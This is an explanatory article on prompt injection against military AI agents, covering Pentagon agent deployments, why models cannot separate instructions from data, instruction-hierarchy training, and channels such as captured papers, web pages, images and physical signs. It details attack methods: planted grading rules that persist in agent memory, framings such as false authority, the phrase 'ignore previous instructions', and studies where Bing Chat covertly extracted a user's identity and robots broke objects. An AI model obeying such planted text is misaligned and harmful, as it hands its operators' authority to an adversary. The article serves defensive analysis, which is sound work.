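# Prompt injection and adversary-controlled inputs against military AI agents

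## What is prompt injection, and which military AI agents does it threaten?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. An attacker plants instructions in material the model will read, and the software then acts for the attacker. The term dates from 2022. Armed forces became exposed when they began using language models for their work, and the exposure has grown quickly. By late 2026, United States military staff had built more than 100,000 small AI agents, the Army was letting agents operate inside its network, and the Pentagon had begun a project in which agents propose targets to commanders.

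### Models, agents and privilege

A language model is a program that takes in text, and in most current versions images, and produces text by predicting one fragment (a "token") at a time. On its own, it can only produce text. An agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools in a loop, with some freedom to choose its steps. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as one that searches a database, sends an email, runs a command on a computer or points a drone's camera. The model writes a request, ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the cycle repeats until the task ends.

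Everything the model works from is in its context window, a single stream of text and images. This includes the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, the result of every tool call and the contents of every file the agent opens. Some of this is untrusted input, which means that someone other than the operator could have written or altered it.

David C wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. How much damage follows depends on the agent's privilege, meaning what it is allowed to read, change or set in motion. If an agent calls tools based on the model's output, David C argued, its designers should assume the worst that an attacker with direct control of those tools could do. An agent that can only summarize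 might produce a bad summary, but if it also had access to secret files and a way to send messages, a planted sentence could make it leak them.

### One crate of papers, six attacks

Suppose an army unit captures a crate of papers and uses an AI agent to sort them. The agent reads the scanned pages, grades each one as urgent, routine or worthless, and writes a summary for an intelligence officer. It can also look up names in a classified database and message other units. Militaries call this kind of work document and media exploitation.

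The enemy expected to lose the building and left one page with instructions for any agent that read it to grade the rest of the crate as worthless and send certain database entries to an outside address. If the agent follows them, the enemy has carried out an indirect prompt injection without ever having access to the system. A direct prompt injection goes through the agent's own input box, as when an intruder with a stolen login types an instruction that overrides the operator's.

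Jailbreaking also happens at the input box, and people often confuse it with prompt injection. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get past limits that the developer trained into the model, perhaps to make it explain how to produce a chemical weapon that the papers mention. This may have nothing to do with the operator's instructions or the contents of the crate.

Data poisoning happens earlier, when the enemy slips corrupted documents into the training data so that the model learns to grade anything about a particular brigade as worthless. The model will then sort the crate wrongly even if every page in it is genuine. An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model misclassify it. If a photograph in the crate shows a missile launcher, a faint pattern printed across it can lead the model to label the launcher a truck, even though the pattern contains no readable instruction.

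Finally, the enemy might use false-data deception, such as leaving a forged order that places the next attack in the north. The agent grades the order urgent and summarizes it accurately, as it should, and the forgery misleads the officer just as it would have if the officer had read it straight from the crate. Paul Scharre's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, lists such deception separately from prompt injection and poisoned training data, and compares the planted falsehoods to "cognitive land mines".

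The distinctions matter because these attacks need different defenses. A filter that catches planted commands does not stop a forged order, and clean training data protects against neither. The line between injection and false data is blurry, though. For example, a page might state that headquarters has already reviewed and discarded the rest of the crate. That statement is not a command, but an agent that reads it might well skip the rest.

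### Agents already in use

Most of the known military agents are on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal to commercial AI models, which opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. In March 2026 Google added Agent Designer, which the company's own announcement, *Gemini for Government* (Kelly, 2026), described as a way to build agents in ordinary language with no programming. By mid-April, staff had built over 103,000 agents and used them in more than 1.1 million sessions, according to an unnamed official in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). A session is one person using one agent once. Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary of defense, gave the round figure of 100,000 on the record that same month in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026).

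The figure is sound, but it counts agents built, not agents in regular use. The average is about eleven sessions per agent. Since a popular agent can account for thousands of sessions a week, a great many of the others must have run only a few times or never. The number of agents has probably risen since. AI Brief's *Pentagon AI platform reaches 1.3M users and hundreds of thousands of agents* (2026) relayed a Pentagon statement to that effect in May, though AI Brief is an aggregator and a weaker source than the other two.

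What these agents read depends on who built them. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* describes agents that can take in "various data sources", turn sensitive unclassified images into memos, and be shared with whole teams for immediate use. (The Defense Department has called itself the Department of War since a 2025 executive order, but changing its legal name would take an act of Congress.) BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that the Pentagon praised Gemini for grounding its answers in cached Google search results. If agents built on the portal use the same feature, anyone who can publish a web page may be able to get text into their context windows.

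Their output is mostly documents. Breaking Defense's list of popular uses includes after-action reports, "staff estimates" (which set out what an operation would require), reports on imagery and analysis of financial data. A person should review each draft before submitting it. One rule about targeting has also been reported, though the evidence for it is weak. Raw Story's *Explosive leak reveals shocking new use of AI in Trump's Pentagon* relayed an anonymous Pentagon source's description of a list of dos and don'ts handed out with Gemini. The list told staff not to use the tool for targeting or threat evaluation "without human validation", which could permit such uses once a person has checked the result.

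The Pentagon has authorized GenAI.mil for unclassified work, including sensitive material that it does not release. The authorization also covers ChatGPT and Grok, which joined the platform on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Officials said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the portal by September, about half a million of them nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). The same week, a top official gave a higher figure of more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). A typical agent on GenAI.mil therefore seems to have little privilege. The risk comes more from the number of users and the sharing of agents, because one agent with a bad source could affect the drafts of thousands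 of people.

Army Cyber Command has fewer agents but gives them more responsibility. Its Task Force Lexington, set up in April 2026, trains agents for jobs such as network analyst and data engineer, tests them in a sandbox (a sealed environment), and then lets them work inside the Army's part of the Defense Department's network. The data they read there can include anything an intruder has left. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, told a conference in October that human operators check the agents' work and retrain them before moving to the next task. Eubank also said that the command limits what each agent may do, as it would for a beginner, and plans to loosen those limits as the agents learn. The Army is buying more network-defense agents through a separate effort, Project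 Griffin.

### Agents in development, on trial or planned

Agent Network is the project closest to weapons. According to the Department of War's June 2026 press release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, its agents will continuously scan defense intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". The Pacific, Southern and European Commands are partners. The department stated that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders stay in charge of every decision. It also promised testing "throughout development and fielding", so the announcement marked a launch and does not prove that commanders have the finished tool.

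Agent Network builds on Palantir's work for the Maven Smart System. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported that Maven's user base doubled during 2026, partly because of the war with Iran. Maven gives some idea of how much data the new agents might read. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the think tank CSIS, cited 179 data sources at the US command for the Middle East in 2024, and more since. Image-recognition models mark possible targets in satellite and drone video. In Maven, a user can then pick a target, look at the strike assets nearby and compare options. As the department describes Agent Network, software would do more of the searching and drafting of options, and a person would then choose among them. An enemy who could influence one of the data feeds could affect that choice by changing which options appear on the list, without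 having to make the agent fire anything.

The office in charge, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, has since been renamed the Super Intelligence Office. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) carried the November announcement, which said existing programs would continue. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reported that experts quickly asked the new office to publish as much as the old one had, which suggests that outsiders may find it harder to follow Agent Network's progress.

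Planning agents are at an earlier stage, or at least a less clear one. Thunderforge, a program of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, supplies agents that help staff at the Pacific and European Commands analyze missions and build simulations. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) repeated a claim that planning teams finished mission analysis 36% faster in independent testing. The item promotes an eBook by the AI company Scale AI, so the figure deserves some caution. The eBook also lists "adversarial manipulation" among the risks to manage. COA-GPT is clearly research. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* describes a testbed in which soldiers draw on a shared map to direct planning agents.

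Two further steps would bring models closer to secrets. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) covered an October pilot in which AI helps manage the classification and handling of sensitive material. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said in September that the department would put frontier models (the most capable commercial ones) on its secret and top-secret networks, Harper reported. He was stating an intention about models, and agents with tools may or may not follow immediately. On GenAI.mil, agents followed models by about three months.

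It is less certain whether other militaries use agents in the sense used here. NATO announced in 2025 that it had bought a version of Maven for its operational command, and China's military uses the term "intelligentization" for the spread of AI through warfare, but neither fact shows that those forces use such agents.

### The officers' warnings and the public record

In November 2025, before GenAI.mil existed, Defense News published warnings from current and former officers that adversaries would probably use prompt injection to steal files or turn an assistant against its users. Liav Caspi, a former member of the Israeli military's cyberwarfare unit, compared a hijacked assistant to "having a spy in your ranks". He thought that no one could fully prevent the attack and advised limiting what an assistant can reach. For example, Ask Sage, a tool on which the Army had spent at least $11 million,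 separates Army data from user prompts and outside sources. Caspi said this separation would confine an injected assistant.

Caspi and Nicolas Chaillan, another of the former officers, both run companies with a commercial interest in the problem; Chaillan founded Ask Sage. The technical core of the warning has independent support, however. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, had publicly called prompt injection an "unsolved security problem", and a researcher had shown that commands hidden in a document about horses could take over the answer of OpenAI's new browser. The article's military evidence is weaker. Andre Slonopas of the Virginia Army National Guard described an exercise in which an AI attacker "absolutely defeated" a human team defending a network, but his example is about the speed of AI hacking, and in his account nobody hijacked a defender's agent.

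Monitoring AI agents has become harder since then. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, a defense intelligence security official not directly involved in Agent Network said that tracking every agent's performance was a major challenge and that governing all of them seemed nearly impossible.

As of early December 2026, no prompt injection against a military agent is publicly known. Outside the military, the Center for Internet Security's *Prompt Injections* (2026) warned American state and local governments in March that hostile groups were testing injections to steal information and gain access to networks. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks by August. The closest thing to an official assurance about military agents is Eubank's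 remark in October that none of Army Cyber Command's agents "have strayed to this point", but it covers only one command and a few months of work. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that the agents are safe. Most of them are less than a year old, and a military that discovered such an attack would have good reason to keep it secret. A military might also fail to notice an attack, since a wrongly graded page looks much the same whether a planted sentence or an ordinary model error caused it.

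## How does planted text become an action by the agent?

When an agent that sorts captured documents opens a page, the software around the model copies the page's text into the context window, alongside the agent's orders. The model then continues the combined text. If the continuation is a request to send a file, ordinary software sends it. The enemy does not have to break into a network or find a bug in the code, because the agent is handling text as its builders designed it to.

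### One sequence of tokens

Before each step, the software joins everything in the context window, including the operator's standing instructions (the "system prompt") and the captured page, into one long text. Labels mark where each part begins and who supplied it. Developers intend the model to use these labels to decide which instructions to follow, giving the system prompt priority over the user and treating tool results as information rather than instructions.

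The software then splits everything, including the labels, into tokens. The model uses all of these tokens to predict each new one, whether it is writing a sentence or a tool request.

A label that marks text as tool output is itself only more input, and no separate part of the model checks who is entitled to give orders. During training, the model learned that text after a tool label is usually material to work with, and that orders are usually followed by compliance. When a captured page contains a sentence phrased as an order, both patterns influence the next token. Whether the model obeys depends on the wording, the training and whatever else is in the context window.

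*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model will read, such as the code of a web page, where a human reader won't see them. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Microsoft's Bing Chat followed planted instructions when a user had the page open beside it. It even followed instructions that it would have blocked if the user had typed them, because the filter covered only the input box. The paper compares processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code from a stranger.

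Planted text can work without a detailed script. In a 2023 test, it instructed Bing Chat to get the user's real name and persuade the user without raising suspicion, but gave no method. Bing Chat made small talk about the next day's plans, learned that the user (a researcher playing a part) was a journalist, and asked whether the journalist wrote under a pen name. Models have improved a great deal since then and resist crude injections much better, but a more capable model also needs less guidance to carry out an attacker's goal once it has accepted that goal.

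### Why the database remedy does not carry over

Software has had a similar problem before. Programs query databases in a language called SQL, and a carelessly written program builds a query by pasting a visitor's input into a line of SQL. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL into a name field can then make the database run it. Parameterized queries prevent this by having the program send the database a query with blanks in it, and the values for the blanks separately. The database determines the command from the query alone, so no text in a value can become part of the command.

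This works because SQL has a strict grammar and the database engine handles commands and values differently. A language model has no such grammar and doesn't handle instructions and data separately. A developer can leave a blank in a prompt for the captured page, but the page still enters the same sequence of tokens as the instructions and goes through the same computation. David C writes in the British article on the subject that inside a language model there is "only ever 'next token'".

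The agent's job also makes it impossible to fully separate instructions from data. Unlike a database, which can store a name without responding to its meaning, an agent that grades captured papers has to act on their meaning, since a page about an attack at dawn should get a different grade from a laundry list. "This file is urgent" and "treat this file as urgent" can have the same effect on a grade, and no grammatical test reliably separates harmless sentences from harmful ones.

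David C concluded that prompt injection may never be fully preventable the way SQL injection is. Even with a complete remedy, SQL injection became rare only after a decade of breaches led to better default settings. Attackers had known of it since the 1990s, and it peaked around 2010.

### Training models to rank instructions

Developers have tried to teach models the distinction that the architecture lacks. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed an "instruction hierarchy" that ranks instructions by source, and training the model to follow the higher-ranking instruction when two conflict. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's current version, which ranks the system prompt first, followed by the application developer, the user, and tool results.

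They define the rule with sets. Let $B_0$ be every response the model could give, and let $C_i$ be the responses that the $i$-th source allows, counting down from the highest rank. Then

$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if } B_{i-1} \cap C_i \neq \emptyset \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Each source of instructions may narrow the choices left by the sources ranked above it. If an instruction would leave no choices, the model ignores it. Suppose the system prompt forbids sending anything outside the unit, and a captured page contains an order to send files to an outside address. No response satisfies both, so the model ignores the page's order.

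To train this behavior, Guo and colleagues had one model write conflicting low-ranking messages, test them on the model in training and revise them. A short program then checked whether each answer followed the higher-ranking instruction. Against people who adapted their attacks as they went, GPT-5-Mini followed the higher-ranking instruction 88.2% of the time after training, up from 63.8%. It still failed more than one time in ten, whereas a parameterized query works every time. The model has learned a tendency from examples, and an attacker can keep looking for wording that the examples did not cover.

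In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) offer an explanation for the remaining failures: a text's style can affect how a model processes it more than its source label does. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different source labels and trained a simple classifier to recognize, from the model's internal activity, which label a passage carried. Then they gave the model text written in the style of a user but labeled as a tool result. Across four models, the classifier gave an average probability of 76% to 88% that the text came from the user, and never more than 20% that it came from a tool.

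Ye and colleagues tried 1,000 times to get an agent to upload a private file, keeping the command the same and varying the text around it. The attack's success rate rose from 2% when the command registered least strongly as user text to 70% when it registered most strongly. They infer that models resist injections mainly by recognizing familiar attacks, and only weakly by tracking where text comes from.

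They also found that the later parts of a long system prompt registered less and less as system text, and that inserting more system labels did not help. A military agent with many pages of standing orders might therefore treat the last pages as less binding than the first. The four models they probed were of moderate size, with 20 to 120 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), so the largest commercial models may track sources better.

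A model that correctly identifies the source of a text can still fail later. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) distinguishes models that overlook a relevant instruction, models that notice both instructions but misjudge which takes precedence, and models that reason correctly and then give an answer that breaks the rule. An operator who finds an agent's reasoning sound therefore still has to check what the agent did.

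### Is natural language the problem?

In *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, a paper for the Australian Army, Freestone (2026) traces the weakness to natural language. A programming language gives each symbol one meaning and makes the programmer spell out everything the machine needs. Natural language evolved among people who both cooperated and competed, so it is ambiguous, depends heavily on context and lends itself to deceit.

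Armies have long worked around these faults with fixed order formats, brevity codes and "readback", in which the receiver repeats an order aloud. Vague orders contributed to disasters such as the charge of the Light Brigade. From the 1960s onward, programmers hoped to instruct computers in plain English, but they failed mainly because it was ambiguous. A prompt window that accepts any text lacks the precautions developed in both fields. Freestone predicts that "the models will improve, the medium (NL) will not", where NL stands for natural language, and advises the army to keep agents away from command systems and confine them to low-stakes work.

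The argument combines two problems that better models affect differently. One is that an agent can misunderstand its rightful commander, which ambiguity explains well. Freestone judged agents "nowhere near reliable enough" to operate a user's computer, based on products from early 2025. Newer models are much better at working out what a user means, so that verdict already looks dated.

An agent can also obey the wrong person, and ambiguity explains this much less well, because a planted order can be perfectly clear. SQL is about as unambiguous as a language can be, yet injection attacks on it were common for years, until programmers gave data a separate channel. Freestone acknowledges the parallel in an endnote and replies that natural language is more vulnerable to injection because it is open-ended, ambiguous and usable by amateurs. Those properties help explain why injections are easy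 to write and hard to filter, but not why an agent obeys someone who has no authority to give it orders.

Soldiers also take orders in natural language, but they rarely obey written instructions they find on an enemy. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, give the example of a drive-through customer who orders a burger and fries, then tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the contents of the cash drawer. They point out that no worker would do it. However the request is worded, the worker knows who is speaking and what customers may ask for.

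They attribute the models' weakness to training choices, missing engineering and a gap in the science, and they write that resistance to injection "requires fundamental advances in AI science". Their view of present models is bleak, but it allows for a possible fix, which Freestone rules out. OpenAI's training result also counts against Freestone's stronger claim, because the trained model resisted attacks more often even though they were still written in ordinary language.

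Freestone's main advice still holds, but for the narrower reason that current models do not reliably keep track of who wrote what. Some of the proposed remedies address misunderstanding, though, and would do little against injection. Strict prompt formats and "back-briefing", in which the agent restates its orders before starting, make the operator's orders clearer, but the enemy's page enters the context window later and does not have to follow the format.

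### Borrowed authority

The agent has permission to take actions such as searching a database or sending a message. The text on a captured page can't do these things by itself, and the person who wrote it has no account on the network, but a successful injection lets that person use the agent's permissions.

Computer scientists call this a "confused deputy" problem. The name comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" about a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, and name a file to receive its debugging notes. The compiler also kept the company's billing records, so it had permission to write to the billing file. According to *Confused Deputy*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, a user who lacked that permission named the billing file as the place for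 the notes. The operating system checked the permissions of the compiler, the "deputy", instead of those of the user who made the request, so it let the compiler overwrite the bills.

The compiler's problem could be fixed with capabilities. A user gives the program a pass to a particular file instead of the file's name, and can give only passes the user already holds, so the request carries the user's authority. An agent receives the request and the material mixed together, and the model may be unable to tell whose wishes it is acting on. David C therefore called language models "inherently confusable" deputies and advised designers to limit what a confused agent could do. The article also passes on a rule of thumb that an agent processing someone's material should have no more privilege than that person. Under that rule, an agent would have no privileges while reading captured papers, because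 the enemy has none.

The damage planted text can do depends on the agent's privileges. Suppose a captured page contains an instruction to report a certain building as an enemy headquarters. An agent that can only summarize puts a false line in its summary. That line may mislead the officer who reads it, but the officer can still check it against the page, and nothing outside the office has changed.

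If the same agent can send messages, it sends the report to other units under the intelligence cell's name. Those units have good reason to trust the cell and don't have the source page to check the report against. A correction may reach some of them too late.

An agent that could task a weapon might turn the report into a strike on the building, though no publicly known military agent has that permission. The planted sentence would be the same in each case and might be just as likely to succeed. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) describes the general pattern as tool use turning a model's mistakes into "state changes", meaning changes in the world outside the conversation.

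As a rough estimate, the expected harm from each injection attempt is $p \times h$, where $p$ is the chance that the injection works and $h$ is the harm it does when it works. OpenAI's training cut failures against adaptive human attackers roughly by a factor of three. If training helped military agents as much, adding a tool whose misuse did ten times as much damage would more than cancel the gain. Better training is still worth having, but it does not by itself justify giving an agent more privilege.

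An agent with few privileges can still contribute to serious harm. Freestone describes triage as a tolerable use because the agent only flags information as important or unimportant, so the worst outcome is that the army misses something important or gives weight to something trivial. That may be acceptable in an office, but if the missed page gives the time of an attack, the harm could be severe even though the agent never touched another system.

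### A handling rule in the crate

In the example of the agent with the captured papers, an injection can keep affecting the agent after it has moved on from the page that carried it. Suppose the crate holds too many pages for one context window, so the agent keeps notes in a memory file and reloads them in each session. Partway through, it opens what looks like a clerk's cover note, which describes papers with a certain stamp as duplicates from an earlier capture and assigns them the lowest grade.

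The sheet enters the context window as a tool result. The agent's task is to grade papers, the note is about grading, and nothing in the operator's orders contradicts it, so the agent gives the next stamped page the lowest grade. It also writes the rule into its own notes, as it would any useful fact about the collection, and may leave out where the rule came from.

The next day another crate arrives and the agent starts a new session. The enemy's sheet is no longer in the context window, but the agent's working notes are, and they contain the rule in the agent's own wording. If models judge a text's source largely by its style, as Ye and colleagues found, the agent may now give the rule more weight than it did when the rule was on the enemy's sheet. This is an inference, since nobody has published a test of it on a document-exploitation agent. The agent grades the new stamped papers as worthless,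 and the officer sees nothing odd in the list of low grades. Removing the original sheet would not help unless someone also found the note.

Planted text can persist in an agent's memory and take effect again after a reset. Greshake and colleagues showed this with a test application built on GPT-4 that had a simple memory. An injection made the model save part of the planted text there. After a reset, the application behaved normally until the user asked it to read its last conversation from memory, which reactivated the injection. The payload was harmless and made the model talk like a pirate. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026) lists persistence as a regular stage of such attacks. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that memory can become "silently authoritative", because a system may reuse a stored remark as if it were established knowledge.

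Freestone recommends restricting even the memory an agent keeps within a session until auditing improves. The advice is sound, but it would make the agent much less useful for this kind of work, because an agent without notes cannot connect a name on the first page with the same name on the nine-hundredth. Recording the source of every note would limit the agent less, provided that something other than the model enforced the recording.

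The cover note is also harder to catch than an absurd command. Unlike the note, an order to email the database to a stranger resembles attacks used in training models and conflicts with the operator's rules. The ranking formula lets a tool result narrow the model's choices as long as it contradicts nothing from a higher-ranked source, so a literal reading allows even a model that ranks its sources perfectly to follow the enemy's grading rule. A stricter policy would be to obey nothing in a tool result, which is how Ye and colleagues describe the purpose of the tool label. The agent would then have to decide whether the note is an order to refuse or a fact about the files to use.

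That decision is difficult in real archives because they are full of genuine cover notes, page-order marks, abbreviation keys and stamps that tell a reader how to treat a file. An agent that ignored them all would sort badly. Chhabra, Datta and colleagues (2025) observe more generally in *Agentic AI Security* that injected text can resemble an agent's legitimate instructions closely enough to be hard to tell apart from its normal work. Human reviewers have the same trouble. They may question a strange outgoing message, but they usually won't question a low grade on a dull-looking page.

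A planted handling rule limits the attacker because it can only change how the agent does its existing work, so it will not make the agent open a database it has no reason to consult. The attacker also has to guess what the agent's work is, and a rule about grading documents will do little to an agent that only translates them. For captured papers the guess is fairly easy, because any army that seizes a crate of them will want to know which pages to read first.

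## Where can an adversary place text and images that a military agent will read?

An enemy can get text to a military agent by leaving papers for soldiers to seize, publishing online, supplying pictures, or putting up a sign where a camera will see it. These routes differ in what the enemy must know about the agent, how many tries it gets, and how much of the message reaches the agent. Most published experiments test attacks through cameras. The case that captured papers and web pages would work relies more on inference from how agents take in text.

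### Captured papers, phones and intercepts

Anyone who handles a document or phone before its capture can plant text or images in it for the agent to read. The attacker mainly has to guess what job the agent does, as with the clerk's cover note. Live attempts are slow because the enemy can put a planted page in every crate but can't choose which crates the other side seizes, and will rarely learn how the agent responded. It is much easier to rehearse. GenAI.mil runs commercial models, so an enemy can first try thousands of wordings on a rented copy, although the copy will lack the military agent's standing instructions and tools.

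Text on a planted page then has to stay legible after scanning. Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, turned 1,000 harmful requests into pictures of black text on white and told four models to follow the instructions in the image. When the type was 6 pixels high, the models complied with 0.3% to 24% of the requests, on one attempt each. Compliance rose steeply as the type grew to about 10 pixels, then leveled off. Heavy blur cut compliance from 18% to under 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 75% to 27% for Mistral-Large-3, while speckled noise made little difference. These were jailbreaks in which the user asked the model to obey the picture, so the rates are a poor guide to how often planted text would hijack an agent. They are more useful for judging how legible the text has to be.

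Some document systems convert a scan to plain text before passing it to the model, which could help the attacker. GPT-4o complied with 36% of the requests when they were plain text but with no more than 8% when they were images, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied about twice as often with text as with images. The gap was much smaller for the other two models.

Translation is probably a weak barrier. In *CHAI* (2025), Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues showed that a driving agent built on GPT-4o followed signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English. If separate software translates a captured page before the agent reads it, a faithful translation will include any planted order, though it might spoil an attack that depends on exact wording. A summary may drop a stray command as irrelevant but keep a planted instruction that looks like a plausible handling rule. The summarizer is usually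 also a language model and has to read the whole page, so planted text could manipulate it too.

An adversary who expects to be overheard can say a prompt injection aloud, and accurate transcription software will write it down. This doesn't require altering the audio to make the software mishear, which is harder. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a study for the think tank RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues altered a recording of someone announcing a retreat so that transcription software wrote down an order to advance. The change was imperceptible to a listener, but the method required full knowledge of the transcription model and stopped working once the researchers played the recording into a microphone and sent it by radio. A bad enough radio link would also stop a spoken injection. In another of the team's tests, static made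 even unaltered clips unusable for transcription.

### Social media, news sites and public code

Anyone with an internet connection can publish text where an agent that reads open sources could find it, but getting the agent to choose that page from among millions is difficult. An attacker would have to guess what the agent searches for, such as the name of a port or a missile type, and then publish something that ranks well for that search. If the agent reviews software, an attacker might plant text in a comment in public code.

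This channel allows by far the most live attempts. If each one works with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ works is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If readings were independent, an injection that works one time in a hundred would have about a 63% chance of working at least once in a hundred readings. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model that ignores one post will probably ignore near copies of it. But the attacker can vary the wording and may get some feedback, since a website's logs record automated visits. An agent that reads cached copies would not appear in those logs.

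Little of the planted text is lost before it reaches the agent. Software that extracts text from a web page generally discards the layout and keeps the words, sometimes including words that a human visitor can't see. But moderators may delete a post before the agent finds it, and a search tool may pass on only a short excerpt. An attacker can allow for short excerpts by keeping the planted text brief and close to the likely search terms.

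### Imagery and captured media

An enemy can alter a drone or satellite picture only by changing what is in front of the lens, but may have chosen every pixel of a photo that soldiers copy from a captured phone or a video that an analyst downloads from social media. The RAND study set digital tampering aside because an enemy would first have to break into the military's network. That assumption is reasonable for a drone's own video feed, but a photo on a captured phone needs no break-in because soldiers bring the file into the network themselves.

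With that much control, an attacker may not need visible words. *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (2026) describes an attack that changes only the picture, not the user's request, and makes the model carry out a task the attacker chose. The altered picture is an adversarial example that delivers a prompt injection, so the attack belongs to both categories.

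Such patterns tend to be fragile. Burbano and colleagues point out that small changes to an image often fail under real-world noise, and a messaging app that shrinks and compresses a photo could have a similar effect. Ordinary lettering should hold up better. Balakrishnan and colleagues did not test compression, but they found that moderate blur barely reduced compliance for three of the four models. Turning the text by 30 degrees, however, halved compliance for Mistral-Large-3. An adversary can make many attempts, since one phone can hold thousands of pictures and each second of video contains dozens of frames, but an agent may look at only a few of them.

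### How a model reads words in a scene

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images. A component called the vision encoder converts the picture into lists of numbers of the same kind that the model uses for text tokens, and the language model then processes both together. Burbano and colleagues write this as

$$y = f_l\big(f_v(I),\, f_t(p)\big),$$

where $f_v$ encodes the image $I$, $f_t$ encodes the operator's prompt $p$, and $f_l$ is the language model that produces the answer $y$. If the image contains a sign, the meaning of its words reaches $f_l$ along with the operator's orders. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that the closer the encoded picture of a request came to the encoded text of the same request, the more often models complied.

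Written words can outweigh what the picture shows. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a benchmark in which misleading text lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by an average of 26 percentage points.

An object detector, by contrast, can only draw boxes around things and give each box a label from a fixed list, so it cannot follow a written order. To fool one, an attacker computes a colorful pattern (an "adversarial patch") that pushes the detector's internal numbers toward a wrong answer. Unlike a patch, a written sign works only if the agent reads it correctly, so a sharper camera and better text recognition can help the attacker.

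### Robots, drones and planted signs

Anyone who can reach a spot on the agent's route, or who owns a roof beneath it, can use this last channel. The attacker usually gets few live attempts, because each one requires putting an object where people may notice it.

In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) examined how the framing of planted text affects a robot. Across 252 runs in a simulated kitchen, they gave robots controlled by GPT-4o-mini household tasks such as putting food in a fridge. In the basic test, the attacker tried to make a single robot break a mug and an egg. The planted text appeared either among the robot's observations, as if the robot had read a notice, or inside its task description. Each percentage below is the average share of the attacker's steps that the robot completed over five runs, not the share of runs in which the whole attack worked.

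| Framing | What the planted text did | Among observations | In the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare instruction | Gave the order with no reason | 20% | 50% |
| False authority | Posed as a system override | 50% | 50% |
| False context | Described the objects as contaminated | 70% | 60% |
| Corrupted task | Reported a fault in the fridge and named another destination | 20% | 0% |
| Command format | Imitated the robot's own action commands | 70% | 60% |

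The robot mostly ignored a bare order on a notice, but adding a plausible reason or a familiar format removed most of the difference between the two channels. When it was given the false report about the fridge, the robot rarely did what the attacker suggested, but it put no food in the fridge in any of the ten runs. In 10 of the 80 runs that tested a single robot on the basic task, it finished both its own job and the attacker's, so a supervisor who checked only whether the food was in the fridge would have seen nothing wrong.

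Attacks that required more steps were less successful. Putting a knife in a microwave takes four steps in order, and notices with that goal got the robot to complete an average of 15% of them. The same three framings averaged 63% when the goal was to break the two objects. The module that planned the robot's work never read the notice and kept issuing proper subtasks.

This simulation differed greatly from a battlefield. It used one small model and one kitchen, and Nagaraja and colleagues inserted the text directly instead of having a camera read it. They therefore describe their rates as an upper bound. Each cell had only five runs, so a ten-point gap between two framings is very little evidence of a real difference.

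Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, printed 20 notes, laid them one at a time on a table beside a robot arm and photographed the scene from above. They asked three models how to sort fruit and vegetables into colored baskets. The 5,670 trials, each with one reading, included a harmless control note. The attacks succeeded 27.0% of the time on GPT-4o, 29.4% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% on Qwen3-VL-32B. The test covered only the plan, so the arm never moved.

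Generic labels never worked. Notes presented as safety rules or operator overrides succeeded in 57% to 80% of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on how the operator had phrased the task. Notes that rewrote the sorting rule worked only when the operator had spelled out a rule for them to replace. A military that tries to protect its agents with more explicit orders could therefore make them vulnerable to this kind of note.

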